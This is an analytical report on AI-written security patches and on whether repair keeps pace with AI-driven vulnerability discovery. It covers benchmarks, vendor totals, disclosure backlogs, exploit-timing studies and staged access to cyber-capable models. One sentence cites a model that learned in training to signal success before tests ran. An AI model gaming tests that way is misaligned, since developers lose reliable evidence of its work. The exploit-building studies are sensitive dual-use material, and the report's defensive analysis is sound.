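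The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these and 11 patches for them, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. The systems had patched 12 of those 25 (48%), compared with 80% of the planted flaws they found, though 25 is a small sample.

DARPA reports an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and a cost of about $152 per task. According to the presentation, the $152 is the average cost of any success, which could be a patch, an input that triggers a flaw, a correct verdict on someone else's report or a correct grouping of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw patched. That includes the cost of finding the flaws and of seven systems often doing the same work, so one good system working alone would probably cost between $152 and $8,300 per patch.

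### Where repairs go wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the planted flaws were to repair by giving them to two simpler agents, Claude Code (Anthropic's general coding tool) and MultiRetrieval (a small agent for writing security patches). Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and received an input that triggered each flaw. Two reviewers then independently checked the patches that passed every automatic test.

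| Agent | Flaws with a plausible patch | Flaws with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 (84%) | 33 of 63 (52%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 (90%) | 31 of 63 (49%) |

Expert review therefore removed more than a third of the apparent successes. This manual checking took two person-weeks and cost more than running the two agents, which used $341 worth of model time.

The competition systems had to reproduce flaws themselves, and some repairs failed at that step. Four flaws in a PDF library went unpatched because no system had managed to trigger them. Another planted flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once discarded working inputs. Three teams let their systems write patches without a triggering input, but held those patches back until later because they were more likely to be wrong.

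Agents also misjudged the cause of some flaws. In Mongoose, a networking library, the build combined many source files into one, but the sanitizer's reports named the original files, so the simpler agents patched those and missed the combined one. Infinite loops are even harder to diagnose, because a program that never finishes may leave no useful record of where it went wrong. Neither the finalists nor the two simpler agents produced a valid patch for seven Java flaws, four of which were infinite loops.

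Agents sometimes looked in the right place but still wrote poor patches. Some patches limited how many times an endless loop could run without fixing the mistake that made it endless. One tried to secure a component that reads XML files but left out a critical setting. Another caused a memory leak by removing a line that released memory. In Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, some patches relied on the length stated in a packet instead of the length the program had verified.

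Tests missed many of these mistakes because nobody had written a test for the behaviour that changed. A patch to an image library, for example, stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at edges. Testing also takes time. Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and building Wireshark took most of that, so the system failed to repair a flaw that one of its agents could patch in the laboratory.

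Extra checks before submission seem to make patches more accurate. Among the finalists, patch accuracy ranged from 23% for the Fuzzing Brain team to 100% for Shellphish, which fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and had strict criteria for rejecting patches. Team Atlanta achieved 84%. Zhang and colleagues attribute Shellphish's perfect score partly to which flaws it happened to patch, and the lowest scores came mainly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks. Still, the more accurate systems commonly tested patches against several inputs that triggered the flaw, fuzzed the patched program or had a model criticise the patch.

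### Fixes that stop the crash but fail the developers' tests

Manual review is too slow for a large benchmark, so *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) used a faster strict check. The researchers collected 112 old bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. When the projects' developers fixed these bugs, they also wrote or changed tests to show how the repaired code should behave. The researchers withheld these tests from the models and later ran them on the AI-written patches.

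| Model | Reported input no longer triggers the bug | Existing tests pass | Developers' new tests also pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

In 101 cases, Opus 4.7 wrote a patch that stopped the reported input from triggering the vulnerability, but 33 of those patches failed the developers' tests. Nearly every patch passed the projects' existing tests, so those tests caught few of the failures.

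One bug in the programming language PHP shows how this happens. PHP's range() function makes a list of values between two endpoints, which can be numbers or text. PHP gives each type of data a number: 5 for a decimal, 6 for text and 7 for an array. To decide whether both endpoints were text, the function checked whether their type numbers added up to at least 12. Two pieces of text add up to 12 (6 + 6), but so do a decimal and an array (5 + 7), so range(9.9, []) made PHP treat the array as text and crash.

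Two patches would stop this crash:

- The developers replaced the sum with a direct check of each endpoint's type.
- A more defensive patch leaves the sum alone and adds a check just before the dangerous step, which reports an error unless both endpoints are text.

Both patches pass PHP's existing tests. The developers' new test also calls range(9.9, '0'), whose endpoints are a decimal and a zero written as text. PHP is supposed to convert the text to a number and count down from 9.9. The developers' patch does this, but the defensive one reports an error. The defensive patch would prevent the crash, but websites that relied on the conversion would stop working.

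A patch that fails the strict test doesn't necessarily leave the vulnerability open, and some failures may be reasonable solutions that differ from the developers' own. Le and colleagues included a bug only if the developers' patch passed every test, so human authors have a perfect score by design. The results therefore can't show that people write better fixes than models. People also write bad fixes, as Microsoft did with its failed SharePoint patch.

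The test could also overstate the models' ability because the bugs were public, so a model may have seen the official fix in training. In a separate trial with web access, an agent looked up the official fix and followed the same approach. The main experiments blocked web searches and removed the projects' later history.

Giving a model more help raises the share of its patches that stop the reported input much more than the share that pass the developers' tests, which are a stricter check. When the prompt included instructions for building and testing C and C++ programs, the first share rose from 72% to 92% and the second from 28% to 36%. For Go programs, showing the model the code that triggered the bug raised the first share by 26 percentage points and the second by less than 7.

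*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) reports lower success with Java. Of 319 AI-written patches for 64 vulnerabilities, 24.8% were fully correct and 51.4% failed both the security and the functional tests. Failed patches were most often valid code that used the wrong repair strategy. Infinite loops were the easiest class, with 45% fixed, although they were among the hardest in DARPA's final. This may be because a patch that sets an arbitrary limit on how many times a loop runs can pass an automated test, whereas the two reviewers in Zhang and colleagues' study rejected such patches.

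Developers often train coding models by rewarding patches that pass tests, so when a weak test lets a bad patch pass, the model learns to write more like it. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites an extreme case in which a model learned during training to end the program with a success signal before the tests could run.

### Repair tools since the competition

AI companies now sell or give away repair tools, and several have published totals:

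| Tool or user | Date | Published total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMender, from Google DeepMind | October 2025 | 72 | Fixes added to open-source projects in six months |
| Claude Security, from Anthropic | May 2026 | over 2,100 | Vulnerabilities patched in the first three weeks |
| Codex Security, from OpenAI | June 2026 | over 70,000 | Findings that human reviewers marked as fixed |
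| Codex Security, from OpenAI | June 2026 | over 500,000 | Findings that the tool itself judged to be fixed |
| Anthropic, on its own systems | November 2026 | over 18,000 | Internal security issues fixed |

CodeMender's total is the smallest but has the clearest meaning, because each project had to accept the change. Some projects had as many as 4.5 million lines of code (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google doesn't seem to have published a newer total. In July 2026 it offered the tool to selected companies for testing and evaluation only (TechRepublic, *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*). CodeMender checks a suspected flaw by building an exploit and running it in a customer-controlled sandbox (Poireault, 2026, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*).

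That same month, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz so that maintainers of C and C++ projects can receive a proposed patch with a report of a memory error. According to Kilian and Ingram, the system checks that each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's functional tests. These are much the same checks that Le and colleagues found too weak. For now, however, Google's engineers also review the patches, and the service sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code.

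Google has since made stronger claims. Its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* promises patches that are ready to install within minutes instead of after weeks of manual work. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google's newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 88.2% on the SEC-bench Pro benchmark and went first to vetted defenders. Neither the promise nor the score shows how many of the patches maintainers would accept.

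Codex Security began as Aardvark, a research agent based on GPT-5, and took its present name in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. OpenAI reports that by June the tool had scanned more than 30 million code changes in over 30,000 codebases. OpenAI also gives two totals for fixed findings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* describes the larger one as findings that the tool had automatically determined to be fixed. Neither total shows who wrote the fixes, and some findings may not have been real vulnerabilities.

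Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, for the patches in the Claude Security total, mostly in their own code. The more than 18,000 issues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) were in Anthropic's own systems. They could include problems other than flaws in code, such as accounts with too much access.

### Whether repair can catch up with discovery

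One argument for AI repair is that it is improving quickly. In Le and colleagues' test, Opus 4.7 passed the strict check 17 percentage points more often than Sonnet 4.0, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. In DARPA's competition, teams patched 25% of the planted flaws in the 2024 semifinal and 68% in the final, although the tasks and rules changed in between. Many of the mistakes in the final also have technical remedies, such as trying an input more than once or fuzzing the patched program.

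A model that has found a flaw and built an input to trigger it already has much of the information it needs to write a patch. Andrew Carney, who managed the competition for DARPA, saw evidence that this information made patching possible where other automated methods struggle.

The case against is that a better patch still needs someone to accept it, a cost that Pesoli and colleagues count separately from preparing the repair. If a maintainer reviews every patch that passes the automatic checks, then:

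review time per good fix = time per review × patches reviewed / good patches

Suppose each review takes 30 minutes and the developers' tests correctly identify the good patches. At Sonnet 4.0's rates, a maintainer would spend about 53 minutes reviewing for each good fix. Opus 4.7 would reduce this to 45 minutes, and a model that never made a mistake would reduce it to 30. The maintainer could get below 30 minutes only by reviewing faster or accepting some patches without reading them.

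AI could also speed up the review by writing tests, explaining the change and looking for ways to bypass the fix. But it would need to know how the software is meant to behave. In the PHP example, the developers decided whether range() should accept a mixture of numbers and text, and a model can follow that decision only if the code, tests or documentation make it clear. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) also argues that passing technical checks may not be enough to make a patch trustworthy in practice.

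Testing a patch is easier to automate than taking responsibility for it. A company that runs its own website can let an AI system install patches, watch for problems and undo a bad change within minutes. The maintainer of a library used in millions of devices can't easily undo a bad patch, and remains responsible for it long after the person who sent it has moved on. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic includes suggested fixes in its reports where it can, but by 2 November it knew of patches for only about 12% of the flaws it had disclosed to open-source projects. Some of those reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, but suggesting fixes has clearly not been enough to clear the backlog.

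On this evidence, AI repair will probably catch up first where automatic checks are strong and the code's owner can approve changes quickly, as with memory errors in a well-tested program at a single company. It will probably take longer for flaws such as a missing permission check in a volunteer's project. The OSS-Fuzz service could soon provide a more direct test, because Google describes its engineers' review as temporary. Data from Google on how many patches maintainers accept, change or reject before and after that review ends would make it much clearer how much of the work still needs people.

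## From a reported flaw to an updated machine

A patch protects users only after the maintainers release it and users install it. Anthropic publishes figures for the earlier steps, from finding a flaw to patching it. Its dashboard shows running totals, and its public ledger lists each finding that the company has reported or plans to report. At first, Anthropic posts only a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that readers can check the details against it later. It adds the project's name and the class of flaw when the disclosure period ends.

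### Anthropic's ledger from May to November

The table covers the dashboard and the ledger from their launch on 22 May. The May total of reports comes from Anthropic's dashboard, and Let's Data Science's *Anthropic Publishes Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Dashboard* quotes its count of 97 patches. The count of 27 fixed entries comes from Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), and the September figures come from his later post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

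| Count | May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | not given | 5,087 |
| Patches on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Fixed entries in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Duplicate entries in the ledger | not given | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn entries in the ledger | not given | 245 | 419 |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 1,862 findings to maintainers after such a review and another 3,225 without one. That left about 28,000 candidates neither reviewed nor reported. Up to 4,147 confirmed flaws had also not gone to maintainers, although some were duplicates or already known. Anthropic blames its own limited capacity for this delay.

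Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings, while the number of fixed entries in the ledger rose by 15. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity calls this a "staggering failure" and asks how 94.2% of reviewed findings can be real when Anthropic has marked far more entries as duplicate or withdrawn than as fixed. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic did not answer a request for comment before publication.

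The figure of 15 is probably too low, since the dashboard's count of known patches rose by 208 over the same two months. The ledger may lag because Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing details, and because it updates the ledger in occasional batches. But all 421 of the earlier patches were more than 45 days old by 2 November, so the waiting period alone can't explain why the ledger had only 217 fixed entries.

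Garrity takes the duplicates as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it is the same bug as another of its own findings. The September ledger better supports his concern, because he counted 18 flaws in it that had patches before Anthropic reported them.

The duplicates still took up maintainers' time, because Anthropic had already sent out many of them. In October the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk, according to Poireault. Its November total, which no longer counted duplicates and some withdrawn findings, was 3,225. If both figures count the same kind of report, Anthropic later excluded more than a third of the reports it had sent.

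The 94.2% rate is compatible with all this, because it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers won't fix. It also doesn't measure severity. According to Garrity, among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

### What share of reported flaws gets fixed

Dividing 217 fixes by 37,966 findings gives 0.6%, but this is not a repair rate. Maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them, and only 13% of the findings had reached them. The ratio also falls whenever a model finds more candidates, even if maintainers work just as fast as before. A repair rate has to follow one group of reports for a fixed time:

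repair rate = reports in the group with a patch after that time / reports in the group

The published totals set an upper limit on the repair rate for the 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May. The 90-day disclosure period for all of them had ended by 20 August. In early September Anthropic knew of 421 patches in total, so even if all of them were for this group, the repair rate after about three months was at most 26%. By 2 November the limit had risen to 39%.

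In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were recent, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and maintainers had too much work. The May reports are no longer recent. Unannounced fixes and mistakes among the reports sent without review could make the true repair rate higher than these limits, but it would take a great many of both to turn 26% into a good result.

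The number of reports without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 in May to 4,458 in November, so by the backlog test, defenders were falling behind on these flaws. Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw is consistent with this. In May, that average could include only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which were probably among the easier or more urgent ones.

### Forty-five reports to curl

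Because Anthropic has too few reviewers, it offers OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request and sends them the results without human review. Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and reviewed about 6,000 when it announced the service on 8 October in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic intends the scanner for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, according to its *OSS Scanner* (2026).

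One of the projects that joined was curl, a tool and code library that other programs use to transfer data over the internet. On 5 November its maintainers received an email with reports of 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. The scanner had rated one of the vulnerabilities as medium in severity and the other 44 as low. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts on the 45:

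| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. VulnCheck's less favourable count dates from before the maintainers had finished reviewing the reports. At that point, curl had confirmed six of 34 reports as vulnerabilities and rejected 19.

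Of the 45 reports, 41 described something worth fixing, but only five described a vulnerability. That is 11%, far below the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. The two figures cover different kinds of findings, because the outside firms prioritize severe ones, while nearly everything sent to curl was minor. Curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they classify far too many bugs as vulnerabilities.

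In an earlier and more valuable discovery, an Anthropic researcher used the scanner in September to find a memory error in curl that could let a malicious server run code on the computer connecting to it. The maintainers think a successful attack would be extremely difficult, but they rated the flaw's severity high, a rating they had given only twice since 2021. They confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened their release cycle from eight weeks to six so they could ship the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report.

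Curl's maintainers had to assess the 45 new reports on top of everything else they receive. By late November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and Stenberg thinks a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented only 14 of them. He says false reports invented by AI have practically disappeared, and a large number of good reports is a much harder problem. Several of the November reports came with patches, and some of those patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to analyse the report and write the fix. When he wrote, 11 of the 41 bugs were still open.

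In July the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. They felt immediate relief and went back to reviewing features and improving documentation. When the pause ended, Stenberg knew of no serious harm from it, but acknowledged it was too early to be sure.

### The load on larger organisations

Organisations with paid engineers also spend more of their time on security. Firefox's developers devote 27% of their engineering effort to security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, as 何 (2026) reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. Ajit Varma, who leads Firefox, is fairly optimistic because he thinks AI lets the team fix flaws before attackers use them.

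Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in July's Patch Tuesday, its monthly batch of security updates, according to Hendrix and Faler. More than 100,000 CVEs had been published by 13 November, or about 315 a day. Most concern software that any given organisation doesn't use, but someone still has to find out which ones matter. VulnCheck attributes the discovery of 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published by early November.

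Opinions differ on whether the load will keep growing. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, saw signs in early November that the flood of patches had peaked. Stenberg had written in October that he expected no decrease for several months. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, warned in November that a "vulnerability tsunami" was still a few months away and would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure.

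### How quickly a fix becomes an exploit

The patch gap used to be less dangerous, because turning a fix into an exploit required scarce experts and often took weeks. The WannaCry attack in 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix that would have stopped it. In 2020 the security company Mandiant found that 16 of 25 vulnerabilities exploited after a fix was released had taken attackers a month or more to exploit. Many organisations built their update schedules around delays that long.

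*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) examined how much AI shortens the time needed to turn a software fix into an exploit. The Anthropic researchers gave several Claude models 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 fixes for the Windows kernel. The models saw the changed source code for Firefox, but for Windows they had only the compiled programs, a reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's public notes. Each model had three attempts at each flaw and no internet access. The researchers first checked whether a model could trigger the flaw, then whether it could build a working exploit.

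| Model | Firefox flaws triggered | Firefox exploits | Windows flaws triggered | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 | 15 of 21 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 | 18 of 21 | 8 |

Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, counting the fastest successful attempt at each. Firefox users waited much longer for protection, with a median of 19 days between a fix becoming public and its release. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and fully exploited one.

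These exploits were not complete attacks. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser or its sandbox. The Windows flaws help only an attacker who already has limited access to the computer. Real attackers also have to choose targets, reach them and avoid detection. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards and told each model which changes were security fixes.

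*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) removed several of these limits. The team, at Epoch AI, used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 against the full Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. The team gave the model a particular version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever was public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that users did not yet have. It then worked alone and identified the security fixes itself.

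KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built web pages that could steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened them. The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October, and each version took 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing.

The six successes are weaker evidence than successes against six separate programs would be. Each time, the model also used a previously unpublished flaw to escape the browser's isolated process, apparently the same one in every version. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 after hearing from the researchers. Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on a similar attempt against Chrome and failed, so the Firefox result doesn't apply to every browser. The result does show that withholding the strongest closed models no longer keeps this ability from attackers.

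### How long updates take to install

How long an update takes to install depends heavily on who manages the machine:

- People who use Firefox at home get updates in the background and only have to restart the browser.
- Companies that use Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating office computers, typically wait seven days before the update has been offered to 90% of their machines. A forced restart comes on day 11.
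- Enterprises in general typically take many weeks or months to deal with a vulnerability, according to Xiao and colleagues.
- Operators of factory equipment and medical devices often have to wait for a scheduled maintenance period or for the manufacturer's firmware, and some have promised customers uninterrupted service.

Organisations don't always patch quickly, even when attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability. The credit rating agency Moody's found that such vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine.

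The pace of Windows Autopatch, which Xiao and colleagues consider fairly fast, was reasonable when an exploit took a month to develop. A company that had restarted its machines by day 11 was safe with weeks to spare. If an exploit takes one day, a company on the same schedule is exposed for up to ten days after every monthly update.

### The outages of November 2026

Organisations test updates before installing them because an update can break a working system. More fixes raise that risk even if each fix is as good as before. If each fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage at a company, a month with 60 fixes has about a 6% chance of at least one outage, and a month with 622 has about a 46% chance.

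In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the US National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, which had to ground flights across the country. Hendrix and Faler write that the rush to patch may be causing such outages. According to 何, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that the number of flaws found by AI could lead to more outages if organisations handle them badly.

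*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, November 2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence linking the November outages to one another or to a cyberattack. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the patching of flaws that AI had found. Of the five outages, only the NSA's has a documented connection to AI, and the connection for the other four is a guess based on timing.

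### Faster releases and shorter embargoes

The most direct way to shorten the patch gap is to release more often. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Suppose fixes become public at random times, each goes into the next release and users install it immediately. If releases come every R days and an exploit takes h days to build, with h less than R, the average time that a fix leaves users exposed is:

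average exposure = (R − h)² / 2R

Using the 12 to 48 hours that GLM-5.3 needed for Firefox gives these results:

| Time between releases | Exploit takes 12 hours | Exploit takes 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14.5 days | 13.1 days |
| 7 days | 3.0 days | 1.8 days |
| 1 day | 3 hours | none |

Moving from monthly to weekly releases cuts the exposure by about four fifths or more, but an attacker still has time to exploit most flaws between the fix becoming public and its release. In practice, that gap is longer when a fix has to spend time in a test version first. Developers could also shorten the gap by keeping a fix out of the public code until the day of release, but open-source projects do much of their reviewing and testing in public.

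Embargoes, the periods during which people who know about a flaw keep it secret, have also become less reliable. Anil Madhavapeddy, the developer whose argument InfoQ covered, found that his own AI agents could work out an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw before a patch was public. Schneier (2026) writes in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* that a "mere rumor" is enough to find an exploit. Shortening the embargo gives rumours less time to spread, but maintainers then have less time to look for variants of the flaw before they release the fix.

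Curl no longer embargoes minor flaws. Since 26 October, its maintainers have asked people to publicly report flaws of low or medium severity, which make up more than 90% of the reports they receive. They hope outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. Stenberg says many researchers use AI after each release to search for mistakes similar to the ones just fixed, and he would rather have that help before the release. He accepts that attackers will get slightly more time to exploit minor flaws.

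Automatic updates shorten the wait on the user's side. Companies often install them on a few machines first, so that a bad update causes limited damage, but the delay gives attackers more time. Microsoft can avoid some of the delay with hotpatches, which fix a running system without a restart. For equipment that can't take frequent updates, Xiao and colleagues are more hopeful about removing whole classes of flaw.

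### Paying for repair

An organisation that controls its own systems can hire more people to patch them. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Mythos, according to Hendrix and Faler. Open-source projects can't hire on that scale, and a contractor who doesn't know the code still needs a maintainer's approval.

Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to TNW (2026). The grants are for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating that work in ways other projects can copy, and developing designs that prevent whole classes of attack. If the credits pay only for the use of AI models, they will do little to relieve the shortage of maintainers' time. Anthropic is also working with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process the reports they receive.

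Curl's month without reports accidentally tested whether companies would pay for repair without being asked. The maintainers promised to keep supporting paying customers throughout July, so a company worried about the pause could have bought a support contract, but none did. Stenberg concludes that commercial users weren't worried, but the companies relying on curl also offered no new money for the work that had exhausted its maintainers.

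## Whether staged access gives defenders enough time

Repairs and updates can take months, so the developers of the strongest models use staged access to give vetted defenders a head start. The head start ends when attackers can get a model about as good, so defenders who get access late or patch slowly may gain little from it.

### Anthropic's widening circle

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among them. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of the new partners supply power, water, health care or communications, or maintain code that others depend on. Anthropic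 estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before using the model.

The company would not yet release such a model to the public, writing on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had sufficiently robust safeguards. Such safeguards are hard to build because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it. About a week later Anthropic released Fable 5, which avoids this problem by blocking much cyber work, whether legitimate or not. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that an Anthropic manager said the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would go to a weaker model.

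In August Anthropic found a way to share the model's results without sharing the model itself. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code through Claude Security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they can't give the model their own instructions, such as a request for an exploit. A person has to approve every patch.

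The widest expansion of access came on 6 October, with Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Security professionals can now apply for one of three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models. The details below come from Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
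| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | 2 days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | 2 weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their registration details and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication. They must also replace their API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, an organisation also needs background checks on staff and proof of its security work, such as professional certifications or credit for a published vulnerability.

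Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients, and it can't yet sell a product that lets customers prompt the model themselves. Most members have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

### OpenAI, Google and Zhipu

OpenAI opened its programme to individuals earlier, expanding Trusted Access for Cyber from a small pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams when it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to TestingCatalog. In May it began a limited preview of a successor, described in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

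Since August, OpenAI has given vetted defenders two levels of access through a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue provides general models without the outer filters that screen cyber requests, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, restricts what they may do and monitors their use. Since September it has also required individual members to log in with hardware security keys.

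OpenAI treats its general models differently. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company planned tests with government agencies and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released Astra, by then rated Critical, to the public 27 days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists the protections: training against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), stricter refusals for users flagged as risky, and monitoring for harmful actions.

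The Critical rating does not determine who can use a model. GPT-6 Cyber is also rated Critical but refuses fewer requests, and OpenAI gave it only to selected Daybreak Red partners in November. EconoTimes reports that the company plans to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers later but has set no date.

Google has also started with selected users, in July for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber and later for Gemini 4 Carbon.

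Zhipu, which publishes its models' weights, could only postpone public access. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened its controls, and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Axios reports that Zhipu acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI warns that users can often easily undo this training.

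Anthropic put the average time to write a fix for a serious flaw at two weeks. Zhipu's delay therefore left most defenders no time to find the flaw first or install the fix afterwards.

### Comparing the lead with the time to repair

Staged access protects against a flaw if defenders finish their work before attackers have a comparable model:

spare time = lead − (wait for access + finding and checking + fixing + installing)

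The lead is the time between the restricted model's release to its first users and the release of a freely available model that matches it. AISI measured a lead of four to seven months over GLM-5.2. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lead of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The table applies these leads to one flaw that a defender finds on the first day. It counts a month as 30 days. It uses Anthropic's two-week average for a fix, except in the third row, where the maintainers take the full 90 days usually allowed before disclosure.

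| Software | Days to fix | Days to install | Spare days, 4-month lead | Spare days, 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser with weekly automatic updates | 14 | 7 | 99 | 189 |
| Office computers on Windows Autopatch | 14 | 11 | 95 | 185 |
| Open-source library in companies that patch slowly | 90 | 90 | −60 | 30 |
| Factory equipment updated once a year | 14 | up to 365 | −259 | −169 |

The 90-day figure for slow companies comes from Moody's, which found three months typical for vulnerabilities already under attack. The yearly update for factory equipment is an assumption. With a six-month lead, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, the library's users would install the fix on the day the lead ended.

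Staged access gives defenders enough time to patch a single flaw in browsers and well-managed office computers, with months to spare. It gives them too little time for much industrial equipment, and no head start helps a device whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates.

A team with hundreds of findings needs more time, because the last flaw in the queue has to wait for all the others. The number of flaws that it can deal with in time is at most:

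flaws fixed and installed in time = fixes per week × (lead − wait for access − installation time)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, its maintainers fix five a week, and users take four weeks to install each update. With a four-month lead (about 17 weeks), the maintainers can protect users from 65 of the flaws. With a seven-month lead, they can protect users from all 100. If the maintainers get access eight weeks after the model's first users, the numbers fall to 25 and 90.

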